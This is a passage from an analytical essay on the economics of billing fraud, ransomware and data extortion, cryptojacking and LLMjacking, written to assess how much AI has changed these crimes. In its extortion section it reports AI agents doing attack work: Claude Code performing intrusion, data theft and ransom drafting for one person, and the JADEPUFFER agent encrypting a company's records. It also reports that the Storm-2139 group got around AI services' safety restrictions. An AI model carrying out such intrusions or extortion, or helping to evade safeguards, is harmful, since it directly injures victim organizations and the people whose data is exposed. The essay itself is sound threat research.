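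International revenue-share fraud is a larger descendant of these schemes. Criminals generate calls to ordinary international numbers and split the receiving network's income, often with the help of a dishonest phone company. National licensing rules for premium numbers don't cover it, because the numbers aren't officially premium. In a 2025 survey of carriers published by Delinian, 67% reported a high volume of this fraud, but 52% said the volume and impact of fraudulent voice traffic overall had fallen over the past year.

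Its cost is harder to establish. *The telecom fraud landscape in 2026*, from TNS, which sells services to phone carriers, cites an industry estimate that telecoms fraud cost $38.95 billion in 2023 and $41.82 billion in 2025. The estimate includes scam texts and fake caller numbers as well as revenue sharing, so it can't be used to measure billing fraud. Even taken at face value, growth of about 7% in two years is less than one would expect if AI had suddenly removed a major obstacle to fraud.

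A newer scheme, SMS pumping, targets the many companies whose websites check a customer's phone number by texting it a code. The company pays for each text, and criminals request large numbers of codes for phone numbers that earn them a share of the revenue. *Understanding IRSF Fraud* (Van and Sivasubramanian, 2025) warns that companies can lose tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars before they notice. It also describes the fraud as manageable, since a company can watch for unusual traffic and limit how many texts it sends. Victims of modem dialers had no such control over their phone companies, which earned money from every fraudulent minute.

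Other criminals still target individuals. *Fake CAPTCHA IRSF Scam and 120 Keitaro Campaigns*, an automated summary of research by the security company Infoblox, describes websites that pretend to check whether visitors are human and trick them into sending up to 60 texts. The scheme dates from June 2020, covers 17 countries and costs each victim about $30. The Moldova operators took more than twice as much per person, and AT&T noticed them within weeks. Small charges spread across many countries are probably harder to spot than a surge of calls to one number.

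### Why AI has made little visible difference

There is little evidence that criminals use AI for billing fraud. The closest study is *Robocalls*, by Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026). They set up more than 100,000 phone numbers in many countries and recorded the automated calls that arrived over nine months. They argue that AI makes such calls easier because it can produce human-sounding voices, translate scripts into languages the criminals don't speak, and help people without programming skills use calling services. They suggest these abilities as reasons for the growth in automated calls, but didn't measure their effect. They also focus mainly on scams, which take money from the person who answers and don't depend on the charge for the call.

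A scammer can take much more from each victim with a convincing voice than with a billing scheme. Altwlkany and colleagues cite an FTC median reported loss of $1,835 for phone fraud in 2025. People are more likely to report large losses, so the typical loss is probably lower, but it would have to be many times lower to match the $30 or $72 that billing schemes took from each victim. Criminals with a good AI voice will therefore probably prefer confidence fraud, including the cloned-voice scams covered later.

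Billing fraud also had little labour left to automate. The Moldova software placed calls by itself, and the sweepstakes seller used a recording that cost him nothing to run. If an AI voice costing 10 cents a minute replaced that recording, his income would fall from 37 cents a minute to 27, and callers would have to stay on the line for more than 20 minutes, instead of 15, for him to earn more than before. They may well stay that long if the conversation is good. But longer calls mean larger bills and earlier complaints, and a 30-day hold gives the phone company time to act on them.

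AI may be more useful for getting past the checks that stop automated programs from signing up to websites, which would help with SMS pumping. This could be happening without much public record, because a company hit by a surge of requests sees phone numbers and has little way to tell an AI from an ordinary script. The lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence that nobody has tried using AI this way than that AI hasn't made this fraud much larger.

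Forecasters should include telephone billing fraud in their reference class even though it has involved little AI so far. Leaving it out for that reason would inflate their base rate, just as leaving out failed schemes does. The fraud spread to new technologies several times, but each of them could run up a phone charge: modems, mobile phones, and sign-up forms that send texts. AI agents that can call or text any number at their owner's expense would be another such technology. If AI does become a large part of telephone billing fraud, the growth will more likely begin when companies routinely deploy such agents than when AI voices become more convincing.

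## Extortion, from locked files to stolen data

In telephone billing fraud, the phone company collects the money, but an extortionist has to collect it himself. He needs a threat the victim believes and a payment channel that the victim can use and the police can't easily trace. Ransomware first appeared in 1989 but took more than twenty years to become a large business, and for much of that time the main difficulty was getting paid.

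### From a Panama post box to Bitcoin

In December 1989, some 20,000 people, many of them subscribers to a British computer magazine, received a floppy disk that offered to assess their risk of catching AIDS. After about 90 restarts of the computer, the program scrambled the names of the user's files and displayed a demand for $189, payable by post to a company with a box number in Panama. Joseph Popp, the American biologist behind the scheme, had to copy and mail a disk for every person he wanted to reach. Victims had to mail a money order and wait for a reply, and few seem to have paid. The lock was also weak, since it left the contents of the files alone, and a free program soon undid it. British police charged Popp, but a judge found him unfit to stand trial.

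Email and the web later made it cheap to reach victims. From about 2004, a program called GPCode encrypted documents on people's computers, and its operators demanded $100 to $200 through e-gold or Liberty Reserve, online payment services that collected little information about their customers. Two cryptographers had described this kind of extortion in 1996. Analysts broke the encryption in early versions of GPCode, but by 2008 it was too strong for them. GPCode still didn't become a mass business, probably because most home users had never heard of e-gold and would have had to open and fund an account before paying. In 2006, another gang told its victims to buy something from an online pharmacy instead.

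Sellers of fake antivirus software took payment by bank card, which nearly everyone had. Their programs pretended to scan the computer, reported infections that didn't exist, and pestered the owner to buy the full version. Brett Stone-Gross and colleagues, in *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* (2011), examined the servers of three such businesses, which together had taken more than $130 million. A little over 2% of people with the software on their computers bought the full version, for around $59, so each infected machine brought in about $1.30 on average.

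That income depended on the sellers keeping their accounts with card processors, which drop merchants when too many customers dispute their charges. The researchers found that the sellers refunded some angry customers to keep disputes down. In August 2011, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that several of the biggest fake antivirus programs had closed or had warned the people who spread their software that they were having trouble processing cards. Police action also contributed. That June, Russian police had arrested a founder of ChronoPay, a payment firm that Krebs had linked to the trade, and the FBI and foreign police had seized servers from fake antivirus gangs, although a gang can replace a server much faster than a merchant account.

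Programs that locked the screen took its place. Russian criminals had already tried this by 2010, collecting money the same way as billing fraud. Victims unlocked their computers by sending a premium-rate text that cost about $10, and one gang reportedly made $16 million. From late 2011, lockers spread across Europe and North America with a notice that appeared to come from the local police. It accused the owner of piracy or of viewing child abuse images and demanded a fine, payable with a prepaid voucher such as Ukash, Paysafecard or MoneyPak. Victims bought these for cash in shops and typed in the code, so no card company could reverse the payment.

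The security company Symantec found the records of one of these operations in 2012. Of 5,700 computers that contacted its server in a day, 168, or 2.9%, submitted a voucher code. At $200 each, the codes were worth $33,600, or almost $6 per computer. Even if the gang had to sell the codes at half price, it earned more than twice as much per machine as the fake antivirus sellers. The timing fits the argument by Lyne and MacColl that criminals innovate when an old source of income closes, though the Russian lockers were making money before the old source closed.

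A competent technician could remove a screen locker without paying the ransom. CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, combined strong encryption with a payment channel that ordinary people could use. The ransom was about $300, payable in vouchers or Bitcoin, and the operators kept the only usable key on their own server. None of these parts was new, because criminals had been able to use strong encryption for years, victims of screen lockers were already paying with vouchers, and Bitcoin dated from 2009.

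Estimates of CryptoLocker's earnings vary widely. The US Justice Department cited an estimate of more than $27 million in the first two months. The security company Fox-IT, which helped to recover the gang's records, thought that about 1.3% of 500,000 victims had paid, for a total near $3 million. *Behind Closed Doors* (2016), by Kevin Liao and colleagues, traced 795 payments worth about $310,000. That figure is a minimum, because it includes only payments the researchers could tie to the gang, while the highest estimate may have included money that reached the same addresses from elsewhere. A forecaster who wanted to know how large the scheme grew in its first year would have to choose among estimates that differ by a factor of almost ninety.

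### Companies, affiliates and stolen files

Vouchers also limited the size of a ransom. A victim would need 300 vouchers of $500 each to pay $150,000, but could send the same amount in one Bitcoin transfer. Once large payments were possible, it made sense to attack organizations, which could afford them. The operators of SamSam, active from 2015 to 2018, broke into hospitals, city governments and companies by hand and locked many computers at once. US prosecutors said they collected about $6 million from more than 200 victims, an average of at most about $30,000 per victim, including those who refused to pay.

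This work was slow and required skill, and gangs expanded it by recruiting affiliates. An affiliate carries out the intrusion using the gang's software, name and negotiating site, and gives the gang a share of the ransom. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) reports that affiliates of Qilin, the group with the most listed victims that quarter, keep 80% to 85%. On Qilin's average payment of $463,000, that is at least $370,000. Some affiliates buy access to already breached companies from brokers. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, the average price of this access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, and brokers received only about $14 million in 2025.

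A ransomware gang's name matters because victims pay before they receive the decryption key, and they have no reason to trust an unknown attacker to send one that works. RUSI's commentary lists distinct brands, which build both fear and trust, among the things that made modern ransomware profitable.

Companies responded by keeping better backups. In late 2019, a group called Maze began publishing the files of victims who refused to pay, so victims faced the threat of leaked data as well as locked computers. Some groups have since stopped using encryption and rely on stolen data alone. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives four reasons: victims restore their systems more easily, security software interrupts encryption, data can be stolen quickly, and companies now fear fines and lawsuits more than downtime. GuidePoint Security adds that groups without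 encryption software don't have to share the ransom with its developers.

But victims of data theft get less for their money. An extortionist can prove he has a working decryption key by unlocking a few files, but he can't prove that he has deleted his copies of stolen data. When police took over the LockBit group's servers in February 2024, they found data from victims who had paid to have it destroyed. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a newer example. After attackers stole customer data through the software company Klue in June 2026, someone reportedly paid for its deletion, but a separate criminal group turned out to have samples of it. Coveware, which advises victims of extortion, thinks such cases are making companies less willing to pay.

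GuidePoint Security's records also include groups that failed, which is rare in the study of crime. GuidePoint has classed 139 new groups as Emerging and expects only about one in three of them to reach its top tier, meaning steady victims over a long period. Those that do almost always show signs of it within six months. The success rate among all attempts is probably lower, since GuidePoint can't notice a group until it lists victims.

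### What victims pay

The longest series of annual ransom payment totals comes from Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions. Bitcoin payments are public, so Chainalysis can add up what a gang received once it knows the gang's addresses. It gathers these from ransom notes, dark-web posts and firms that help victims, according to SANS, a security training organization. The figures below come from IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*, The Record, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The 2021 total is calculated from IBM's statement that payments fell by $416 million in 2022.

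| Year | Ransoms traced by Chainalysis | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | not given |
| 2022 | $567 million | 79% |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | 72% |
| 2024 | $892 million | 64% |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | 28% |

Estimates of ransomware payments rise as investigators identify more of the criminals' cryptocurrency addresses. Chainalysis first estimated 2024 payments at $813 million, and it expects its 2025 total to reach about $900 million. It raised its 2022 figure by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. TRM Labs, a competitor, counts about $850 million for 2025, roughly level with the year before, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026). Both firms therefore estimate that criminals earned about the same in 2025 as in 2024,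 although the criminals claimed 40% to 50% more attacks.

The sudden drop in the payment rate is more doubtful than the totals, because investigators will find more 2025 payments and gangs sometimes exaggerate the number of their victims. Coveware's series, which covers only its own clients, shows a longer decline. About 85% of them paid in 2019, according to Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*, and 23% paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. Coveware reported another record low for the second quarter of 2026. When criminals had only stolen data, 19% of clients paid in the third quarter of 2025 and 15% in the second quarter of 2026. Surveys of companies show higher rates, partly because some include only companies whose data the attackers encrypted.

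No one has a full-year figure for 2026 yet, but GuidePoint Security used TRM Labs' data to compare two large groups in the first half of 2025 and of 2026. Akira's payments fell from 78, worth more than $42 million, to 39, worth $8.7 million. Qilin listed twice as many victims on its site, 659 against 326, but its payments fell from 65, worth $26.8 million, to 43, worth $19.9 million. Victims who pay quickly often never appear on a gang's site, so dividing payments by listed victims doesn't give a true payment rate. Still, Qilin went from one payment for every five listed victims to one for every fifteen, which shows that its affiliates did much more work for each payment.

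In the second quarter of 2026, Coveware's clients paid a median of $150,000 but an average of almost $1.9 million. A few very large payments raised the average, many of them from law firms to a group called Silent Ransom. Its members phone employees while posing as the IT department, and some have walked into offices and talked staff into letting them use a computer. Coveware's account of the most lucrative campaign of the quarter doesn't mention AI.

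### Extortionists who use AI

Established gangs were using chatbots for routine tasks well before anyone reported an AI-run attack. Leaked conversations from the BlackBasta group, cited in RUSI's commentary, show members discussing the use of ChatGPT to write scam emails, fix faulty code and check stolen email addresses.

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described a more ambitious case, in which one person used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organizations, including health providers, emergency services and government bodies. The person directed the campaign and gave Claude standing instructions. Claude helped with everything from finding ways in to drafting the ransom notes. It also chose which data to take and read the victims' financial records to judge what they could afford. The person threatened to publish the stolen data rather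 than encrypting the victims' files, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic closed the person's accounts and didn't report that anyone had paid. The same report described a seller who apparently couldn't write ransomware without Claude's help and offered the results to other criminals for $400 to $1,200, so the seller's income didn't depend on victims paying.

PromptLock, a prototype that researchers at New York University built to test the idea of AI-powered ransomware, got more attention that month but earned nothing. The security company ESET found it on a site where people upload suspicious files and, without knowing its origin, announced it as the first of its kind. Ordinary ransomware carries finished code, but PromptLock used a language model to write code for each machine, pick out sensitive files and compose the ransom note. The researchers designed the attack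 themselves and ran it only in a laboratory. They estimated that one complete attack used about 70 cents' worth of a commercial model. ESET noticed that the Bitcoin address in the program appeared to belong to the currency's anonymous inventor, so a real victim's money would not have gone to the attacker.

JADEPUFFER was a real attack with a similar flaw. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, a report for the security company Sysdig, calls it the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. The AI agent broke into one server, collected passwords, moved on to a company's database and encrypted 1,342 configuration records. It issued more than 600 sets of commands, and when a login failed, it found and corrected the fault in 31 seconds. It then deleted the originals and left a demand for Bitcoin, but it had generated the encryption key at random and never saved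 it, so paying couldn't have brought the records back.

The payment address in the note appears throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation as an example, but it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark can't tell whether the model copied the address from its training data or the operator controls it. Nobody has reported a ransom payment to JADEPUFFER.

It is also unclear how much of the work people did. According to RUSI's commentary, a person chose targets, built the infrastructure and supervised throughout. Clark infers autonomy from the speed of the corrections and the explanations the agent wrote into its own commands, but he did not see the instructions it received and doesn't know where it got the database password. His evidence is stronger for the middle of the attack than for its beginning and end.

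In July 2026 the same operator came back with better software. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, found the same contact address, a program aimed at companies' own AI models, and a key that the operator could now return to a victim who paid. Clark estimates that rebuilding one such model costs a company $75,000 to $500,000. The operator still had no site for publishing stolen files and seems not to have taken any. But the operator fixed the most obvious fault in about three weeks, so bungled ransom demands may not protect victims for long.

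In *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, Uren (2026) mentions two more hackers who broke into their targets' systems but struggled to get paid. One used several language models to breach nine Mexican government agencies within weeks, and another, in Ethiopia, hacked at least 14 companies with partly automated attacks.

FulcrumSec, a data-extortion group active since autumn 2025, has the opposite strengths. It gets into companies by simple means, mostly exposed passwords and keys, and uses AI afterwards. In one negotiation, the group explained step by step how a customer's identity could be linked across the victim's databases, from name and bank account to notes about personal hardship. GuidePoint Security inferred that a language model had done the analysis, because the databases were too complicated for people of the group's known ability to untangle in the time. GuidePoint also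 found British spellings that may point to fluent English speakers in the group, so the polished prose is weaker evidence of AI than the speed of the analysis.

FulcrumSec told the website DataBreaches.net that it had stolen 1.3 terabytes of data from the drug company Novo Nordisk, including private AI models for drug discovery. It said a team of AI agents had examined the models and that the data could save a competitor three to five years of work. It demanded $25 million. In an earlier case, it claimed to have used a key stolen from the victim to pay for ChatGPT's summary of the victim's files. People still broke in, set the price and ran the negotiations. Uren says the group has sometimes collected ransoms, but no one has published an amount.

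Other groups use AI to sound better informed than they are. DragonForce tells victims and prospective affiliates that it has staff lawyers who understand the reporting rules victims must follow, but GuidePoint Security believes these lawyers are a language model. Global Group advertised AI help with negotiations in 2025, according to Check Point's *Ransomware in Q2 2025* (2025).

Leak Bazaar tried to make money from stolen data after the victim had refused to pay. Its advertisement appeared on a Russian-language forum on March 25, 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Leak Bazaar*). Thieves would hand over at least 100 gigabytes from a company with revenue above $10 million. Software would remove the junk, rebuild the databases and sort the contents into categories such as unpublished financial results, research and personal data, and human analysts would check the result before sale. The thieves would keep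 70%. A buyer could pay full price for exclusive use, or half price for data that others could buy too, so the shared option earned more only if at least three people bought.

In The Record's *New criminal service plans to monetize data stolen by ransomware gangs*, Lyne, a police officer, and MacColl, the researcher who wrote RUSI's commentary, both doubted the idea. Lyne asked why criminals would bother when easier money was available, and MacColl thought that studying one victim's files in depth didn't suit groups that depend on volume. Buyers also can't test a company's secrets the way they can test a stolen password. The evidence so far supports these doubts. Ransomware.live's *Leakbazaar* page shows nine victims and nothing new after May 10, and WatchGuard's *Leak Bazaar* entry lists amounts from $7,000 to $100,000, but there is no public evidence of a sale. Rapid7 describes how some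 gangs had already auctioned data when negotiations failed, so Leak Bazaar mainly added the sorting.

### Cheaper break-ins and doubtful promises

With AI, the person in Anthropic's report and the hackers in Mexico and Ethiopia did alone what would usually take a team. Like Popp in 1989, they then had trouble getting paid, but for a different reason. Bitcoin had long since solved the problem of sending the money, but their victims had little reason to trust a stranger to keep his side of the bargain.

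For established groups, AI has so far made existing steps cheaper. SentinelLABS's *LLMs & Ransomware* similarly finds gains in speed, volume and languages but no change in the basic methods. The benefit to a group depends heavily on which step AI improves. Suppose a group steals data from many companies and 15% of them pay $150,000 each, an average of $22,500 per victim. If AI made breaking in free, the group would save the $439 that access costs. If AI analysis of the stolen files persuaded 18% to pay instead of 15%, the group would gain $4,500 per victim, about ten times as much.

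FulcrumSec is betting on that second improvement. Arete (2026), which responds to attacks for victims, also saw other groups increasingly using AI in the first half of the year to find valuable material in stolen data. There is little sign yet that this works. The share of Coveware's clients paying in data-only cases fell over the same period, although it might have fallen further without AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports Chainalysis's suggestion that closer analysis of stolen files may be one reason for the higher median ransom in 2025, but a shift towards larger victims would have the same effect. AI doesn't make a promise of deletion more believable, and may make it less so, since criminals can also use AI to fake evidence of a theft. Recorded Future's *Dealing with AI-Generated Extortion* notes how hard it is for a company to prove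 that nobody took its files.

Akira's history is the best reason to take easier break-ins seriously. The group's 2025 income came largely from a single flaw in a widely used brand of firewall, and fell by almost 80% when it found no similar flaw. An AI that reliably found such flaws could restore that income and would weaken Lyne and MacColl's claim that gangs already have all the access they need. The INC and Lynx groups appear to be trying something like this. Uren links them to a large AI-driven campaign that collected passwords in June 2026, and reads it as an attempt to make up for less frequent payments by attacking more often.

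Qilin has already tested, without AI, whether more attacks bring in more money. It recruits openly and asks newcomers for a deposit, whereas Akira probably wants personal references. In return, newcomers get the brand, software and negotiating site that the lone attackers lacked. A novice with a capable AI agent could join on the same terms. GuidePoint Security suspects that Qilin may already be left with less experienced affiliates, who often fail to destroy a victim's backups. In the first half of 2026, the group had twice as many victims but made a quarter less money.

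## Stolen computing power, from cryptocurrency mining to AI accounts

Unlike extortionists, who need their victims to pay, people who steal computing power would rather go unnoticed. For years, criminals had little reason to do this. They controlled botnets well before Bitcoin appeared in 2009, but used them mainly for junk email and for click fraud, in which software secretly clicks on advertisements to earn the criminal advertising fees. Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues point out in *Botcoin* (2014) that these schemes make money from each computer's separate internet address, and the speed of its processor hardly matters.

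Before Bitcoin, companies rented out processing power, but a criminal who wanted to sell it had to find a customer who had a large calculation to run and would trust him with the data and the result. With Bitcoin, he no longer needed a customer, because the currency's network paid him directly. A home computer mining alone might take more than a century to earn a reward, so miners join pools, which combine the work of many machines and divide the coins.

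### Bitcoin botnets

Huang and colleagues examined more than 2,000 malicious programs from 2012 and 2013. They collected the payment addresses the criminals used and used Bitcoin's public ledger to look up what mining pools had paid each one. Ten operations earned at least 4,500 bitcoin in two years. Bitcoin's price rose from about $10 to about $1,000 over that time, so their income in dollars depends on when they sold. Most operations sent their coins to an exchange within days.

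According to UC San Diego's *Using stolen computer processing cycles to mine Bitcoin*, a botnet of 10,000 computers earned about $100 a day, or one cent per machine, at the height of the Bitcoin rush. By February 2014, it would have earned less than $10 a day, because miners share the rewards in proportion to their computing power and specialized chips had left home computers with a tiny share.

Criminals who took up cryptocurrency mining late did poorly. Krebs on Security (2013) described FeodalCash, which had recruited 238 affiliates to spread its mining program. It had mined about $14,000 worth of bitcoin, or $59 per affiliate.

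ZeroAccess was a much larger botnet. Symantec estimated that it had 1.9 million machines and that mining would earn an average of 41 cents a year on each, or about $2,100 a day in total (CoinDesk, 2013). Wyke (2013) assumed fewer but faster machines and calculated that mining would earn $645 to $12,891 a day, depending on whether a bitcoin was worth $10 or $200. He estimated that click fraud earned the same botnet $90,000 to $200,000 a day, at least seven times as much. The operators turned the mining off. Wyke wondered whether they found bitcoin too unstable or too hard to cash out, but by his estimates click fraud was also a more profitable use of the machines.

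Symantec also found that mining cost the owner of an infected computer about 29 cents a day in extra electricity. If the thief earned 41 cents a year from that computer, he made less than half a cent for each dollar the owner spent on the extra electricity.

In June 2014, the security company McAfee concluded that mining cryptocurrency with botnets brought little or no return, according to The Register's *Got a botnet?* (2014). That was a fair judgment of Bitcoin, but a forecaster who extended it to all mining would have been wrong, because botnets later made money mining Monero, a currency launched two months before McAfee's conclusion.

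### Monero and the few who got rich

Monero made home computers worth hijacking for mining again. Its calculations need a lot of fast memory, which suited ordinary processors better than the specialized chips of the time, and its payments are harder to trace.

*A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) examined 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019, of which about 1.2 million were mining programs or their helpers. It grouped related samples into campaigns and used the payment addresses in them to check what mining pools had paid. It found 2,235 campaigns that had mined about 741,000 Monero, more than 4% of all Monero in circulation and worth roughly $58 million when the pools paid it out. The true total is higher, because some pools publish no records.

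The average mining campaign earned about $26,000, but few earned close to that. The ten largest mined 60% of the coins, and one of them made about $20 million in three years. But 2,013 campaigns mined fewer than 100 coins each, worth less than $8,000 at the average price. A ready-made mining program cost around $35 on criminal forums, so almost anyone could try. A forecaster who knew only the total would badly overestimate what a typical newcomer earned.

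Thieves in this scheme are paid through mining pools, but banning a thief from one pool did little. In September 2018, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported the largest campaign's addresses to several pools. One pool banned two of the addresses, and the operator moved his mining to another pool. Some pools refused to ban anyone.

Monero's developers probably hurt these campaigns more, though unintentionally. They changed the currency's calculations in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019 to discourage mining with specialized chips. Honest miners only had to update their software, but a botnet operator had to update thousands of hijacked machines. After the first change 28% of the campaigns were still active, after the second 11% and after the third 3.5%. Some would have ended anyway, and a few of those still active after the third change may just have been slow to update. Machines with outdated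 software kept running the calculations after they stopped earning the thief money, so the victims kept paying for the electricity.

### Mining in web browsers

Coinhive, which launched in September 2017, let website owners mine Monero on visitors' computers while the page was open. The company kept 30% of the coins. It presented the service as an alternative to advertising, but didn't require websites to ask visitors first. Hackers soon put the code on other people's sites. *A first look at browser-based cryptojacking* (Eskandari et al., 2018) counted 30,611 sites with Coinhive's code in December 2017. Some in the security industry expected mining to replace ransomware.

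Most of these sites probably earned little. Eskandari and colleagues obtained the records of a company that ran the code on more than 11,000 "parked" web addresses, which have no real content. In about three months, the sites had 105,580 visits averaging 24 seconds and earned $7.69. That is about 1.1 cents an hour for 704 hours of mining. Coinhive estimated that a site with 10 to 20 visitors at any time would earn $101 a month, or 0.7 to 1.4 cents per visitor per hour. The two rates are similar, so the parked sites made so little mainly because visitors left quickly. Eskandari and colleagues thought advertising would have earned them ten to a hundred times as much.

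Sites where visitors stay longer could earn more. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018) estimated that Pornhub could earn up to $50,000 a day, but found that average revenue was only moderate. *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (2018) measured Coinhive as a whole and put its output at about $150,000 a month. If Coinhive passed on 70% of that to 30,611 sites, the average site would have received about $3.40 a month. The output and site figures come from different months, so this average is only a rough guide.

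Coinhive closed on March 8, 2019, saying its service "isn't economically viable anymore". The company blamed a fall of as much as 85% in Monero's price over a year and a change to the currency's calculations. Later that year, Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues (2020), in *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*, rechecked 2,770 websites that an earlier team had found mining. Only 24 were still mining. The researchers also checked 500 of the sites by hand and found that 58 still contained Coinhive's code, which no longer did anything.

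The 24 remaining sites used eight different mining programs, and a search for those programs found 632 sites. Revisiting old sites can't reveal new ones that use unfamiliar code, so 632 is probably an undercount. But even several times as many sites would be far below Coinhive's peak. Rivals already offered the same service when Coinhive closed, but with the coin's price so low, they had little reason to compete for its users.

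### From cloud servers to AI models

A thief who hijacks a home computer gets only that machine's computing power, but one who breaks into a cloud account can order more machines at the owner's expense. Eskandari and colleagues mention mining incidents at Tesla and the Los Angeles Times in early 2018 that began with badly secured cloud accounts. As Charles Parks's case showed, a thief can profit from mining even when the coins are worth far less than the computing, because someone else pays for it.

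The same cloud accounts increasingly came with access to language models. Sysdig named LLMjacking in May 2024, after its researchers saw intruders use stolen cloud credentials to find out which models a company's account could run. Sysdig calculated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day, a widely repeated worst-case figure that assumes an intruder uses an expensive model up to the account's limits all day. Muncaster reports that some later victims lost $100,000 in a day. Both figures are victims' losses and don't show how much the thieves earned.

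Intruders adapted quickly. *LLMjacking*, an article for Sysdig (Morin, 2026), describes attackers who added the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to their targets within days of its release. At first they used models that the victim had already switched on, and later tried to switch on others.

Criminals also began reselling stolen access to AI services early. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using its customers' credentials to run AI image models. It sued that December and, in February 2025, named four people in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam as members of a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group collected credentials that customers had exposed on public websites, got around the AI services' safety restrictions, and sold the access with instructions for making forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft won a court order to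 seize a website the group relied on, and some members began blaming one another. The group's buyers were paying for cheap computing and for a service that no legitimate seller offered.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a report for the company Pillar Security, describes a more ordinary shop. Automated scanners searched the internet for AI systems that companies had left open. A second operation tested which models each system offered and how well they worked, usually two to eight hours after a public scan had listed the system. A marketplace then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the official price.

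Pillar's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions over about 36 days, an average of 972 a day. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from someone outside the LLMjacking campaign, who seemed to be looking for ways into companies' internal systems. The sessions were also only attempts on decoys, so the count measures how hard criminals were looking for access, not how much they sold. Pillar calls the campaign the first of its kind with a commercial marketplace and an identified operator, though Storm-2139 was selling access more than a year earlier.

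### Competing with cheap access

Someone who steals AI access also has to compete with people who get it cheaply without breaking into anything. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes Chinese resellers known as "transfer stations". Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models in China, so developers there send their requests through a reseller's foreign server and pay in yuan. Prices are typically 70% to 90% below the official ones.

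Most of the methods Qian lists don't involve hacking. Resellers sign up for many accounts to collect free credits, buy other people's unused allowances, and divide one $200 subscription among several customers. Some buy accounts with stolen cards, but Qian couldn't establish how many. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) likewise traces the demand to regional restrictions and to official prices that small users can't afford.

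Matt Lenhard investigated the same market in 2026. skybrian-links' *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* quotes his description of a package offering $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, about 2 cents on the dollar. He found price-comparison sites and affiliate programs, and counted 3.6 million visits a month to the ten busiest resellers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that Lenhard's main source was a single Chinese forum thread, so details of how the trade works deserve some caution.

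The supply of free access has also grown. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified 513 open-source projects that repackage the free versions of AI products so that other software can use them, 93% of them created in 2026. That share overstates the growth if older projects have disappeared from the site the researchers searched. Even so, few markets for stolen goods face this many free alternatives.

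Customers often don't get the model they pay for. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers in which a model sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with almost 84% for the real one. A reseller can secretly substitute a cheap model and charge for an expensive one without stealing anything. Resellers can also keep their customers' requests and the answers, which may be worth selling to companies that train their own models. Some Chinese developers say this is the main source of profit, but Qian found no proof that resellers do it systematically.

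### A hijacked computer and a stolen account

The largest campaign that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil studied gives an idea of what one mining machine earned. A pool operator told them that one of the campaign's payment addresses had received 362.6 coins from 5,352 internet addresses, and another 1,283.7 coins from 8,099. At the campaign's average price of about $122 a coin, that is about $8 and $19 per internet address over the whole period. These figures only approximate earnings per machine, because several machines can share an internet address and one machine can use several.

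Suppose a thief takes over a company's AI account and uses $1,000 worth of service at official prices before the company cuts him off. The table shows what customers would pay him for that usage at the prices above, and what they would pay for Sysdig's worst-case day.

| Price charged | Per $1 of official usage | For $1,000 of usage | For $46,000 of usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace in Cohen and Fogel | 40 to 60 cents | $400 to $600 | $18,400 to $27,600 |
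| Typical reseller in Qian | 10 to 30 cents | $100 to $300 | $4,600 to $13,800 |
| Package quoted from Lenhard | about 2 cents | about $20 | about $920 |

At the marketplace's prices, this one account brings in 20 to 75 times as much as a mining machine did. At the lowest price, it brings in about the same. The thief must share the money with whoever found and tested the account, whereas a miner pays only a small fee to the pool.

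Unlike a miner, the thief has to find customers. To collect the $18,400 to $27,600 in the table, he would need people who wanted $46,000 worth of AI that day. A thief can run up charges much faster than he can find buyers, so the bill is a poor guide to his income.

A thief who does find buyers, though, keeps more of what his victims lose than a miner does. The ZeroAccess miners earned less than half a cent per dollar of stolen electricity, and Parks earned less than 29 cents per dollar of stolen computing. An LLMjacker who sells all his stolen usage could get up to 60 cents per dollar.

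Nobody has published a total for criminals' income from LLMjacking that could be compared with the $58 million from Monero. Most of the evidence that this income is large comes from companies that sell protection against LLMjacking.

### The clearest case so far

Morin calls LLMjacking "the new cryptomining". That seems right as a description of how criminals adapt, since thieves were reselling access to models within months of the first known cases. LLMjacking is the clearest case in these histories of a scheme that moved to AI and gained a new source of income. AI has made little visible difference in billing fraud, and in extortion it has mostly made existing steps cheaper.

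But the thieves are stealing AI rather than using it to commit crimes more effectively. Their success is good evidence that criminals will steal any new resource that companies sell by the unit and bill for later, but weak evidence about schemes that depend on AI being persuasive or skilled.

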